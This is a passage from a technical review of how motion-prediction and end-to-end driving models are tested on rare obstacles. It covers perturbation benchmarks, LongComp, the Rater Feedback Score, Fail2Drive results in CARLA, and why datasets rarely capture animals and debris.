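| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 5.16 | 9.44 → 9.37 | 23.45 → 6.30 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 → 1.59 | 3.96 → 1.75 | 18.74 → 1.46 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 → 1.81 | 2.49 → 2.40 | 20.70 → 1.31 |

The largest error increase in the benchmark, 1,444.8%, occurred when MultiPath++ was given the wrong heading. Before forecasting, these models rotate the whole scene so that the road user always faces the same way, and a wrong heading therefore turns the map and all the traffic by 90 degrees. All three learned models did far worse than constant velocity, which ignores the recorded heading. Retraining removed the problem completely for MultiPath++, making it one of the easiest faults in the benchmark to fix.

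Percentage increases also depend on a model's error before its input is altered. The LSTM had the largest error with a wrong heading, 23.45 m, but its increase was only 354% because it was already inaccurate. Retraining can also change this baseline error. MultiPath++ retrained without maps had an error just 16% higher when the map was missing, partly because its error with the map had risen from 1.34 to 1.56 m.

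The largest remaining increase after retraining was 87.5%, for MultiPath++ with a single observation. It was 85.8% before retraining, so training on late detections barely helped this model, although it greatly helped MotionCNN. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues suggest that such training is of little use when past observations are the only extra information a model has. That explanation fits the LSTM but not MultiPath++, which also receives the map and information about other traffic.

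They also found that removing information improved many forecasts. Once retrained, MotionCNN forecast half of the road users more accurately without the map than with it. They take this as a sign that the models may not learn the right relationships, and warn that retraining protects only against disturbances someone has anticipated.

### Late detection as a stand-in for a sudden pedestrian

Late detection is the closest of the three disturbances to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, because in both cases the predictor has the class and the map but almost no record of the road user's past movement. A missing map or a wrong heading can make any forecast less accurate, however long the road user has been in view.

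The test is still easier than real driving. The single remaining observation includes a speed because Waymo built these tracks after the drive, whereas a car that has only just detected a child has no reliable speed for her. The people in the test were also mostly walking normally, and the benchmark only removed their earlier observations. Vehicles made up 86% of the 63,645 road users and pedestrians 11%, so the 87.5% figure mostly describes vehicles.

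The eight-second average is also a poor fit, because a sudden crossing can be over in one or two seconds. A more useful test would score only pedestrian predictions over the first two seconds, with speed estimated only from the readings the car would have had.

Both studies tested models designed between 2020 and 2022, so their percentages do not indicate how accurate current predictors are. Their methods have stayed useful for longer. Bahari later co-wrote UniTraj, whose difficulty measure Stoler and colleagues used in a test that does not alter the recordings.

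### New combinations of familiar situations

LongComp changes which recordings a model learns from. The idea comes from image labelling, where a model that has learned from pictures of wet dogs and dry cats might have to label a wet cat. Stoler and colleagues describe each road user's situation with two contexts. The ego context covers the motion and surroundings of the road user being forecast (not the self-driving car), including its speed relative to the limit, its lane, and its distance to crosswalks, signs and lights. The social context covers whether nearby road users are ahead, behind, oncoming or crossing, how fast the gap to them is closing, and how close they and the forecast road user would come to reaching the same point at the same time.

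These descriptions contain 346 numbers for the ego context and 1,443 for the social context. A small neural network compresses each description to 16 numbers, and a clustering algorithm then sorts the compressed descriptions into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts, separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The descriptions use only the observed past, so no future data can leak into the contexts.

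Stoler and colleagues next computed the average Kalman difficulty of each context, then repeatedly removed the hardest ego context and the hardest social context from the training data until the test set was large enough. In this open-world setting, at least one context in every test combination is absent from the training data. For the easier closed-world setting, they returned half of the removed pairings to the training data, so that it includes both contexts from each test case but never together.

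They trained a version of the Motion Transformer (MTR), an established predictor, on about 500,000 road-user tracks from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Their main measure of the gap is the percentage increase in average displacement error, final displacement error and Brier-minFDE, averaged over the three. The gap was 5.0% in the closed world and 14.7% in the open world. Both test sets were about 20% harder than the matching familiar data by the Kalman measure, so the scores are weighted equally across difficulty levels to correct for this. Since the rise in difficulty was similar, the much larger open-world gap probably reflects the missing contexts.

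Their remedy adds two parts to MTR between the stage that encodes the scene and the stage that produces the forecast. One is a set of small networks whose outputs the model mixes in proportions that depend on the two contexts, so that it can combine familiar pieces in new ways. The other is an extra training task, which is to estimate how large the Kalman filter's error will be. Together they add fewer than 100,000 parameters to a model with about 2.5 million.

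With both parts of the remedy, the published gaps fell to 2.8% and 11.5%. However, Stoler and colleagues measured them against the original MTR's error on familiar combinations, which the remedy also reduced. The gaps are larger when measured against the improved model's own error on those combinations.

| Setting and model | Final error, familiar (m) | Final error, new (m) | Published gap | Gap against the same model |
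| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed world, MTR | 4.63 | 4.99 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Closed world, with remedy | 4.41 | 4.84 | 2.8% | about 7% |
| Open world, MTR | 4.33 | 5.15 | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Open world, with remedy | 4.28 | 5.01 | 11.5% | about 13% |

The remedy therefore made forecasts somewhat more accurate in general, including on new combinations, where the final error fell by about 15 cm. It did not clearly make the model more robust to novelty. In the closed world, accuracy improved more on familiar cases than on new ones, so the gap between them grew.

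The 14.7% gap measures how well a model trained on a large amount of traffic handles a new arrangement of traffic. The gap may be larger for a mattress or a moose, which is much further from the training data.

None of the tests so far requires a forecast for an animal or a piece of debris. LongComp and the 2023 benchmark score only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and the study of altered roads scores only vehicles. These tests cover unusual driving by familiar road users, or ordinary motion with damaged inputs. The WOD-E2E dataset of difficult drives contains real animals and debris, but its main score rates the ego vehicle's planned path.

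### Rating the car's own path

Sample scenes on Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page include a flock of birds, a deer at night and a fallen scooter. Xu and colleagues argue that the usual scores work poorly in such scenes. Displacement error counts only the recorded path as correct, although braking and steering around the obstacle might both be fine. Another popular score, PDMS, checks plans for collisions, which requires the position and future motion of everything nearby. These are hard to supply for every bird in a flock. PDMS also penalises leaving the road, which may be right in an emergency.

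Their alternative, the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), uses human judgement. For each scene, raters pick the moment when the car has to make a decision. An existing model generates up to 64 possible five-second paths, and software narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The raters then choose three to score, at least one of which has to be a good way to drive. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency, and raters can deduct more when a path has several faults.

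The score then depends on how close the model's plan comes to these paths. At 3 and 5 seconds, let $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ be the distances between the plan and a rated path, along and across the direction of travel. With tolerances $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$, a rated path worth $s$ points gives the plan

$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right)}$$

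For rated paths that start at 11 m/s or more, the tolerances are 4 m along the path and 1 m across it at 3 seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at 5 seconds. They shrink to half these values at very low speeds. A plan within tolerance gets the full $s$. Xu and colleagues take the best of the three results at each time, average the two times, and raise anything below 4 to 4. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page describes a slightly different rule that uses the closest rated path instead of the best result. The overall score is the mean over 11 types of scene.

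Suppose a car meets the birds at 15 m/s, and the best rated path, which raters scored 10, slows down. The model's plan brakes less, so it is 6 m farther along than that path after 3 seconds and 7 m farther after 5. The error at 3 seconds is 1.5 times the tolerance, which gives a score of $10 \times 0.1^{0.5} = 3.2$. The error at 5 seconds is within tolerance, so the score there is 10. If no other rated path fits better, the plan's RFS is the average of the two, 6.6.

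The tolerance along the road is generous, which Waymo attributes to the difficulty of judging depth from camera images. As a result, a plan that leads to a collision can still get full marks. For example, the rated path might stop 3 m short of a deer while the plan ends 4 m beyond it.

Like displacement error for a planned path, RFS does not directly measure how well a model forecasts the motion of others. A model can score 10 by slowing down for the birds without predicting where they will fly, and one with an excellent internal forecast can still plan a bad path.

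### What current models score

Poutine, the best model with a detailed report in Xu and colleagues' 2025 comparison, scored 7.986. Waymo is holding no formal contest in 2026 but has kept the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page, and scores have risen slightly since. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.079, and *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.110. The highest published score by early December 2026 appears to be 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). Seo and Joa used Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before planning, with an added controller that adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the path.

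These differences are small. Adding more cameras to Xu and colleagues' baseline raised its score by 0.08, more than the 0.056 gap between DriveMA and the record. The 0.025 gap between GGDriver and the record is roughly what a model would gain by improving from the minimum score of 4 to the maximum of 10 in six of the 1,505 test scenes.

Scores for individual scene categories are more relevant to rare obstacles than overall scores. GGDriver scores 8.100 on pedestrian scenes and 7.854 on cyclist scenes. The pedestrian scenes include people who cross while hidden from view or behave unexpectedly. A smaller version of DriveMA scores 8.060 overall but only 7.251 on "Spotlight" scenes, which Waymo selected as especially challenging.

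*HERMES* (2026) compares five models on animals and debris, all well below the leaders. Its own model scores 7.40 in this category and 7.39 overall. Of the other four, two do better on animals and debris than overall and two do worse. This is weak evidence that such scenes are no harder than the rest of a difficult dataset. The category also includes flooded and badly damaged roads, so there is no separate score for animals.

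Scores may also be rising partly because some models are trained on the metric used to test them. Poutine's developers used RFS as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the part of GGDriver that chooses between candidate paths also learned from RFS. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that models trained this way may overfit to a metric's thresholds.

The most direct challenge to RFS is *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Annotators compared planned paths with the recorded drive in 151 WOD-E2E scenes and judged whether each plan added a danger. They found added dangers in 65% of plans from the paper's reimplementation of Poutine and 51% of plans from RAP, another strong model. Among the plans with the highest RFS, 40% still added a danger. One plan with a perfect 10 failed to yield to a cyclist.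 The rated path it matched also failed to yield, although the recorded driver had yielded.

The annotators were told to flag any plausible added risk, so these percentages are not collision rates. The three annotators who agreed most closely were also researchers on the project, which proposes a rival metric. But the cyclist example does not depend on that metric, and it shows that a plan can match a top-rated path and still be less safe than what the recorded driver did.

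RFS is also an open-loop score, so it does not measure how a deer would react to the car's new path. Xu and colleagues chose recordings because simulating the sensors realistically would have taken too much computing power.

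## Testing with unseen obstacles in simulation

A recording of a driver braking for a deer cannot show whether a model would have stopped, because the recorded car brakes whatever the model plans. Suppose a model replans every tenth of a second, and each plan holds the current speed for a tenth of a second, then brakes exactly as the driver did. At 15 m/s, such a plan ends only 1.5 m beyond the driver's stopping point, well within the Rater Feedback Score's margin along the road. On a real road, the car would never slow down, because each new plan would postpone the braking again.

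An open-loop test does not show where the model's own decisions would take the car, because each new frame puts the car back where the driver had it. Some tests that involve simulation have the same weakness. In NAVSIM v1, the model plans once from recorded observations, and software then simulates the car following that plan for a few seconds in a scene that does not react. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes it as an open-loop test with simulation-based scores. A test can show whether the car would have stopped only if it keeps running the model with fresh sensor data from wherever the model's decisions have taken the car.

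### A hundred pairs of routes

Fail2Drive, released in April 2026, tests driving models on unseen obstacles in the CARLA simulator. Earlier CARLA benchmarks mostly test models on the scenarios they trained on, so a high score may reflect memorization. Gerstenecker and colleagues added obstacles that CARLA does not normally contain and built 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 m, in one large simulated town. Both routes in a pair have the same road, start, goal and traffic, and differ only in the new element. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on one route, and a deer crosses at the same place on the other. If a model stops for the pedestrian but hits the deer, the difference cannot be due to the road or the traffic.

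The new routes cover 17 classes of scenario in four groups:

- **Slow or stop:** the car has to brake for something with an unfamiliar look, such as an animal, a snow-covered stop sign or a pedestrian emerging from behind an unusual object.
- **Steer around:** an unfamiliar object, an oddly parked car or an altered construction site blocks the lane.
- **New behaviour:** the car has to do something that its training rarely showed, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following people who are walking in the lane.
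- **Ignore:** the new element needs no reaction, as with a construction site in another lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop.

Routes in the new-behaviour group are less closely matched to their counterparts. The counterpart of a blocked road is the same road with nothing on it, so the drop in score combines the effect of an unfamiliar obstacle with the effect of having any obstacle at all. The animal routes are better matched, because the car also has to stop on their counterparts.

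Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models three times each. Their rules forbid training on the new routes, scenarios or objects, but allow pretraining on real driving data or internet images.

### Driving score, success rate and their harmonic mean

The driving score (DS) rewards progress and multiplies in a penalty for each infraction. If the car completes $R_i$ percent of route $i$ and commits infractions with penalty factors $p_{i1}, p_{i2}, \dots$, each below 1, then over $n$ routes

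$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{q} p_{iq}$$

The success rate (SR) is the percentage of routes that the car finishes without an infraction. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, specifies that driving too slowly and straying from the route's lane do not count against success. The harmonic mean combines the two scores:

$$\mathrm{HM} = \frac{2\cdot\mathrm{DS}\cdot\mathrm{SR}}{\mathrm{DS}+\mathrm{SR}}$$

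The harmonic mean of driving score and success rate stays low unless both are high. If a collision multiplies the driving score by 0.6, a car that hits the obstacle on every route and then finishes would have a driving score of 60, but its success rate and harmonic mean would both be zero.

Across the seven models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. The mean success rate dropped 15 percentage points, from 63% on the familiar routes to 48% on the new ones. Relative changes can make a weak model look robust. Orion's success rate fell by only 11.5%, but it succeeded on just 46% of the new routes, whereas PlanT 2.0's fell by 31.8% and it still succeeded on 58%.

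### Results by obstacle

The table gives harmonic means on the new routes for the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar ones. The last column is the average relative change from the familiar routes.

| Group | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Mean change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow or stop | 70.9 | 71.1 | 77.0 | 86.6 | −7.2% |
| Steer around | 40.8 | 45.9 | 40.4 | 36.2 | −33.6% |
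| New behaviour | 42.6 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 36.7 | −53.6% |
| Ignore | 82.3 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 82.9 | −4.4% |

Animals belong to the slow-or-stop group, where the drop was small. That group also includes altered stop signs and cars that brake without brake lights, so the 7.2% is not for animals alone. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to upright animals, such as deer and zebras, than to compact ones.

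The animals also replace the pedestrian in CARLA's existing crossing scenarios, which changes how the crossing figure looks much more than how it moves. A model can pass by treating a deer as an oddly shaped pedestrian. A real deer may stop, turn back or bolt, and Fail2Drive provides little evidence about whether a model can forecast that. The scenarios where pedestrians step out from behind unfamiliar objects have the same limit. They test whether a model expects people to emerge only from behind the usual objects, but not whether it can cope with a more sudden appearance.

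Unfamiliar objects in the lane caused much more trouble. HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo scored between 11 and 12, and TransFuser++ scored 23, although many of the objects were large and plainly visible to both camera and lidar. These models already have difficulty steering around things, and scored only about 56 to 68 in this group with CARLA's usual obstacles.

When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero. They suspect the model had learned a shortcut, changing lanes in response to the lidar pattern of CARLA's standard construction site.

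When the road is completely blocked, the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. TransFuser++, the model that drove into a vehicle it had detected, still had the smallest drop of the four, at 26.7%, and PlanT 2.0 had the largest, at 69.5%. Another scenario puts a large wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to the printed road and even identified a vehicle in the picture. The picture cannot fully explain the failures, because one of the five walls was plain brick and a harmonic mean of zero implies that the models failed there too.

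Avoiding people walking in the lane is closer to a forecasting problem, because the car has to allow for a change in their motion. Models often followed too closely and collided when the pedestrians paused. The score of SimLingo, which can describe its decisions in words, fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of these runs. It slowed down, but its descriptions often referred to a car or cyclist that was not there.

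### True positions and wrong paths

PlanT 2.0 gets a box and a speed for each object in its input directly from the simulator. It scored highest of the seven learned models on the familiar routes, with a harmonic mean of 86.4, but fell to 64.8 on the new routes. TransFuser++, which has to detect objects itself, scored higher there, at 67.5.

In *PlanT 2.0*, the same researchers (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) had already examined how the model makes its decisions by editing the objects in a scene one at a time and watching how the planned path changed. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the model still planned to swerve as if the site were in its own lane. When they left the warning sign in place but removed the cones behind it, the model planned no swerve. The closed-loop test in Fail2Drive confirmed this, as PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero when only the sign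 was left.

A second shortcut involved the car's own heading. PlanT 2.0 learned by imitating a rule-based expert, which pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear. In the training data, the lane is therefore always clear once the car has begun to turn out. When the researchers rotated the car by about 10 to 15 degrees while oncoming traffic was still approaching, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. An ordinary open-loop test on the expert's recordings would be unlikely to expose this shortcut, because in those recordings the car turns out only when the lane is clear.

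PlanT 2.0 had also learned to anticipate CARLA's scripted events. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle, and the model slowed down before the car moved. It could recognize the scene in advance from its unique arrangement of parked cars, so the early braking is not evidence of good forecasting. Braking early also made the simulator start the parked car later. The ego vehicle then got closer to it than in any training example, and at less than 6 m the model planned to drive on at 36 km/h.

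### Would better perception be enough?

These results are good evidence that better perception alone would not fix PlanT 2.0. The warning-sign test is the clearest case, because the model's input includes construction objects.

The evidence is weaker for other obstacles because PlanT 2.0 does not receive the true positions of all objects. According to its 2025 description, its input includes static objects only from construction scenes and pedestrians only while they are moving. Fail2Drive must have added at least some other static objects, since the model swerved for a mailbox on the centre line, but it may not have added the wall. If Fail2Drive kept the pedestrian filter, people who paused in the lane were missing from the model's input while they stood still, and hitting them would count as a perception failure after all.

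*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) describes a system that adds checks to a learned driving model. The system rejects any plan that would make the car hit a detected object, then looks for another manoeuvre. It succeeded on 83.4% of all 200 routes with its own detectors and on 90.3% with true object data from the simulator. *AutoAgent0* identifies perception as the main remaining bottleneck.

The two findings are compatible, because accurate positions help a system that has a rule against driving into occupied space much more than they help a model that has learned to swerve when it encounters cones.

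Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's data, which they had extended to cover the new scenarios. It scored 94.6 on the new routes, which shows that a car can solve them. The score doesn't show that hand-written rules generalize better than learning, because a fair comparison with PlanT 2.0 would need the original expert's score, which they don't report.

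None of the seven models is a stand-alone motion predictor, and Fail2Drive scores only how the car drives. Many of its obstacles are also easy to forecast. A wall or a pile of hay bales stays still, so a constant-velocity model would forecast it perfectly, and failing to stop for one is a perception or planning error.

In the scenario most informative about forecasting, a vehicle takes the ego vehicle's right of way at a junction. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles do this. When an ordinary car did it, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often, apparently because they had learned that ordinary cars yield. PlanT 2.0 receives the car's position and speed, so a straight-line extrapolation would probably have revealed the conflict.

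### Later entries

Scores on the new routes rose quickly during 2026. The highest-scoring learned systems add software to an existing driving model without changing the model. *AutoAgent0* and *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) each introduce such software. Both scored highest with BridgeDrive, a learned model that uses cameras, lidar and radar, and the table lists those two combinations.

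| System | Success rate (%) | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TransFuser++ | 61.1 | 67.5 |
| TFv6 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| BevAD | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| BridgeDrive | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| BridgeDrive with ROSE-Drive | 94.0 | 91.4 |
| Extended rule-based expert | 95.3 | 94.6 |

ROSE-Drive's result comes close to the expert's, but the obstacles were not entirely unseen. Huang and colleagues used 68 of Fail2Drive's 200 routes for development, and had coding agents revise the system's rules after runs on the benchmark. The neural networks' weights stayed fixed, but these revisions make the benchmark a weaker test of unfamiliar situations.

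The results from before those revisions are more informative. They cover two other driving models on the familiar and new routes combined. With ROSE-Drive added, success rose from 64% to 82% for AutoMoT and from 67% to 80% for SimLingo. After the revisions, the success rates were 89% and 92%, so a good part of the improvement came from rules the developers had written for other benchmarks.

AutoAgent0's score does not account for the time its large language model takes to respond. When the system rejects every plan from the driving model, it uses the language model to choose a manoeuvre, and the simulator pauses until the answer arrives. The median wait was 4.2 seconds, in which a real car travelling at 15 m/s would cover 63 m. The system also includes pedestrian and obstacle detectors trained on extra CARLA data, and its developers did not measure how much of the gain came from these detectors.

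Both systems use simple rules to forecast how other road users will move. AutoAgent0 assumes that vehicles keep their current steering and acceleration and that moving pedestrians continue in the direction they face. ROSE-Drive extends each tracked vehicle along its observed course at its estimated speed. These forecasts are close to constant velocity, yet they were evidently good enough for high scores on Fail2Drive. This result may not carry over to real traffic, because most of the benchmark's new obstacles stand still or follow a simple script.

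### From the simulator to the road

CARLA's images are only roughly realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real driving, but they argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads. This is plausible for a model trained in CARLA. But a model trained on real driving might fail in CARLA simply because the images look artificial, and still handle a real deer well.

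The size of the drops is even harder to transfer. CARLA's standard scenarios contain so few kinds of obstacle that a model can do well by memorizing them. Real recordings are more varied, which may discourage such shortcuts. But real animals and debris also behave in more ways than Fail2Drive's do, and its paired design deliberately leaves out the effect of an unfamiliar place. PlanT 2.0 had trained on roads in the town that Fail2Drive uses. When the researchers left that town out of the training data, the model's score on CARLA's official validation routes there fell by more than half.

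The results for single obstacles also rest on few cases. The hundred pairs cover 17 classes, or about six pairs per class, and repeating a route three times does not add new situations. UniAD's score for steering around obstacles rose by 84% on the new routes, from about 7 to 13. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to have raised the score, so some of these differences probably reflect chance or obstacles that were easier to pass.

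Scoring rules can distort the results as well. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs when textures covered part of the sign. SimLingo usually still recognized the sign but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalizes. A traffic engineer would probably consider that much less serious than running the sign.

A more worrying flaw affects Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark whose evaluation protocol Fail2Drive follows. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller often overrides a model's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. This can cancel a swerve around an obstacle. Without this override, UniAD's driving score on ten routes fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the score of another model, VAD, hardly changed. A baseline that ignored all sensors and drove along the route at 5 m/s scored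 48.6. Fail2Drive uses Bench2Drive's version of UniAD, so UniAD's results there may partly measure the controller. The four best models came with their own evaluation code, and the study did not test them for this.

Some newer tests use more realistic images. AlpaSim, for example, reconstructs recorded scenes and renders what the cameras would see from the car's new position. More realistic images do not make other road users react to the tested car, however. In the AlpaSim runs reported by *Lao Siji* (2026), road users repeat their recorded movements, so a pedestrian who waited for the original car will still wait if the tested car stops, and one who crossed in front of it will keep walking even if the tested car is about to hit them.

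*OpenLongTail* (2026) tested two models in unusual AlpaSim scenes with cyclists, uncommon vehicles, work zones and complex intersections. Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8% of the scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 61.1%. These rates are imprecise, since the percentages fit a test of only 17 or 18 scenes. Seo and Joa used Alpamayo 1.5 with an added controller to reach the highest published Rater Feedback Score, which is an open-loop measure. The set-ups differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat a high open-loop score as evidence that a car would avoid a collision.

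A larger photorealistic test, NavSafe-∞, contains 280 safety-critical scenarios. *AutoAgent0* reports that eight driving models without added checks succeeded in 12% to 43% of cases in the category for crashes with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. These scenarios have no familiar counterparts, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity and how much from the danger of the situation.

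## Why rare events are scarce in driving data and how they are collected

A motion predictor can learn how a real deer bolts only from recordings of real deer, because obstacles in a simulator move the way a programmer scripted them. Public driving datasets contain almost no such recordings. A car has to drive a very long way before a deer runs in front of it, and dataset builders record in only a handful of cities. They also lose many of the rare events their cars do encounter, because they drop short tracks and label only common kinds of object.

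### Low frequency

Take an event that a car meets once per million miles on average. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds 574 hours of driving. If we round that to 600 hours and assume an average of 20 mph, it comes to 12,000 miles. For events that occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of meeting at least one in $m$ miles is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda m} = 1 - e^{-0.012} \approx 1.2\%$$

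If an event occurs on average once every million miles, recording at least one example with 95% probability takes about 3 million miles of driving. At an average speed of 20 mph, that is 150,000 hours, or about 17 years for one car driving around the clock. A thousand cars would need about a week, so a company with a large fleet can collect rare events far faster than a university lab.

The 1.2% applies to 600 hours of driving chosen at random. Ettinger and colleagues selected Waymo's 574 hours from a collection orders of magnitude larger. Selection makes an event more likely to be included only if it matches the selection rules.

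Some dangerous events are much rarer than one in a million miles. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, cite an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year between 2011 and 2014. Americans drove about three trillion miles a year in that period, or about 60 million miles per debris-related crash. Harmless encounters with debris are far more common but still slow to record. Nekrasov and colleagues drove for several hours on public roads and obtained two labelled sequences of objects lying in the road.

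### The curse of rarity

More miles do not fully solve the problem, because the few rare examples are mixed in with millions of ordinary ones. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gave this problem its name. The events of interest are so improbable that most available data contain little information about them. Driving also suffers from the older "curse of dimensionality", in which each added variable, such as the weather or the number of road users, multiplies the possible situations and spreads the data more thinly.

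Their argument concerns the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to a model's parameters that would improve its output on a given scene. Let $X$ be the gradient from a randomly chosen scene, for one parameter. Training averages it over a batch of $n$ scenes:

$$\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i$$

Suppose the gradients from ordinary scenes average out to zero, so that all the useful signal comes from rare scenes, which make up a share $\rho$ of the data. A developer could then ignore the ordinary scenes and count only the rare ones:

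$$\mu_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{scene } i \text{ is rare}]$$

Both averages have the same expected value, $\mu$. But if gradients are typically as large in ordinary scenes as in rare ones, their variances are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_1) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mu^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\mu_2) = \frac{\rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mu^2}{n}$$

and it follows that $\mathrm{Var}(\mu_1) \ge \mathrm{Var}(\mu_2)/\rho$. With $\rho = 10^{-6}$, the ordinary scenes make the variance at least a million times larger. Put more simply, if one scene in a million is rare and each training step uses a random batch of 1,000 scenes, only about one step in a thousand includes a rare scene at all.

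The factor of a million assumes that gradients are equally large in rare and ordinary scenes, and that those from ordinary scenes average to zero. These assumptions probably do not hold at the same time. Liu and Feng expect gradients to be equally large mainly at the beginning of training. The model still has a lot to learn from ordinary scenes then, so their gradients do not average to zero. Later in training, these gradients nearly average to zero, but they are probably smaller too. The real factor is therefore likely to be lower, though it still favours training on a larger share of rare scenes.

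Liu and Feng also warn against keeping only the crashes, because a model needs near misses to learn what separates them from collisions. Motion predictors have a similar problem. Suppose one in 1,000 people standing at a kerb steps out in front of the car. A predictor trained only on recordings of those who did would forecast a crossing every time someone stood at a kerb, and the car would brake for all of them. The collector therefore has to keep recordings of people who stayed put.

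The probability of dangerous behaviour is hard to estimate accurately when it is tiny. Liu and Feng note that overestimating it makes a car too cautious, while underestimating it leads to unexpected failures. If the true probability is one in a million, a forecast of one in 100,000 is ten times too high, even though it is off by less than 0.001 percentage points.

### Many kinds of rarity

Collecting many examples of one rare event, such as deer on the road, does not supply examples of another, such as mattresses. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio et al., 2025) reviewed 78 datasets and sorted the abnormal things in traffic by what makes them abnormal, such as their location, category, motion or condition. A fallen tree is a familiar object in an unusual place. A lion in the lane belongs to a category missing from the model's training data, and a car that cuts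 across four lanes is an ordinary object moving in an unusual way. The tree is easy to forecast once it has been detected, but the lion and the car cutting across lanes are not, and training a predictor on examples of one helps it little with the other.

A hypothetical example shows why the long tail is hard to cover. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event and each occurs on average once per 10 million miles. A car then meets some rare event about every 10,000 miles. But after 6.4 million miles, any particular kind still has a 53% chance of never having occurred, so about half the kinds are missing from the recordings, and many of the others appear only once.

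### Tracks that the filters drop

To train a predictor on a rare event, a developer needs a usable track of it. In its forecasting data, *Argoverse 2* scores only road users that stay in view for a full 11 seconds. The average track lasts 5.16 seconds, so a typical road user does not count towards a model's score. A dog that crosses a ten-metre road at 5 m/s is on it for two seconds, so at best it ends up among the unscored tracks.

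A separate Argoverse 2 dataset contains 1,000 sensor recordings in which annotators drew labelled boxes around objects, but only those within five metres of the drivable area. A deer standing eight metres from the drivable area has no box until it comes within five metres, so its track lacks the seconds just before it started to move.

Ettinger and colleagues filtered the Waymo motion data differently, using database queries for interactions between pairs of road users, such as merges, turns across traffic, close passes and hard acceleration. A raccoon crossing an empty street matches none of these. If a car brakes hard for the raccoon with another vehicle close behind, a query may select the two vehicles, but the recording then shows a driver braking for no visible reason because the raccoon is not in the data.

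These filters exist for good reasons. A two-second track is too short to score a six-second forecast, and some selection rules favour unusual events. Argoverse 2, for example, ranked tracks partly by object category and how unusual their motion was. This brings in more motorcyclists and sharp manoeuvres, but it can favour animals only if the dataset has a label for them.

### Label sets without animals or debris

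The table shows the object classes in three widely used sources of forecasting data. Argoverse 2 has two rows because its forecasting and sensor datasets have different labels.

| Dataset | Object classes | Classes scored in forecasting | Animals | Debris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo Open Motion | 3 | 3 | No class | No class |
| Argoverse 2, forecasting | 10 | 5 | No class | No class |
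| Argoverse 2, sensor | 30 | None | "Dog" and "animal" | No class |
| nuScenes | 23 | 1 (vehicles) | 787 boxes | 3,016 boxes |

*Argoverse 2* mentions pets among the road users whose motion a car should forecast, but its forecasting dataset has no object type for them. The five moving types are vehicles, buses, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and the other five are static types such as construction cones and riderless bicycles.

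The Argoverse 2 sensor dataset has better coverage, with at least 6,000 boxes for 26 of its 30 classes, including dogs. Each dog in view gets ten boxes a second, so 6,000 boxes amount to only ten minutes of dogs in view. Since each recording lasts 15 seconds, they could come from as few as 40 dogs. The separate "animal" class is one of four with too few boxes for the developers to evaluate. Their baseline detector also performed poorly on dogs, so a car using it would often have no track from which to forecast a dog's motion.

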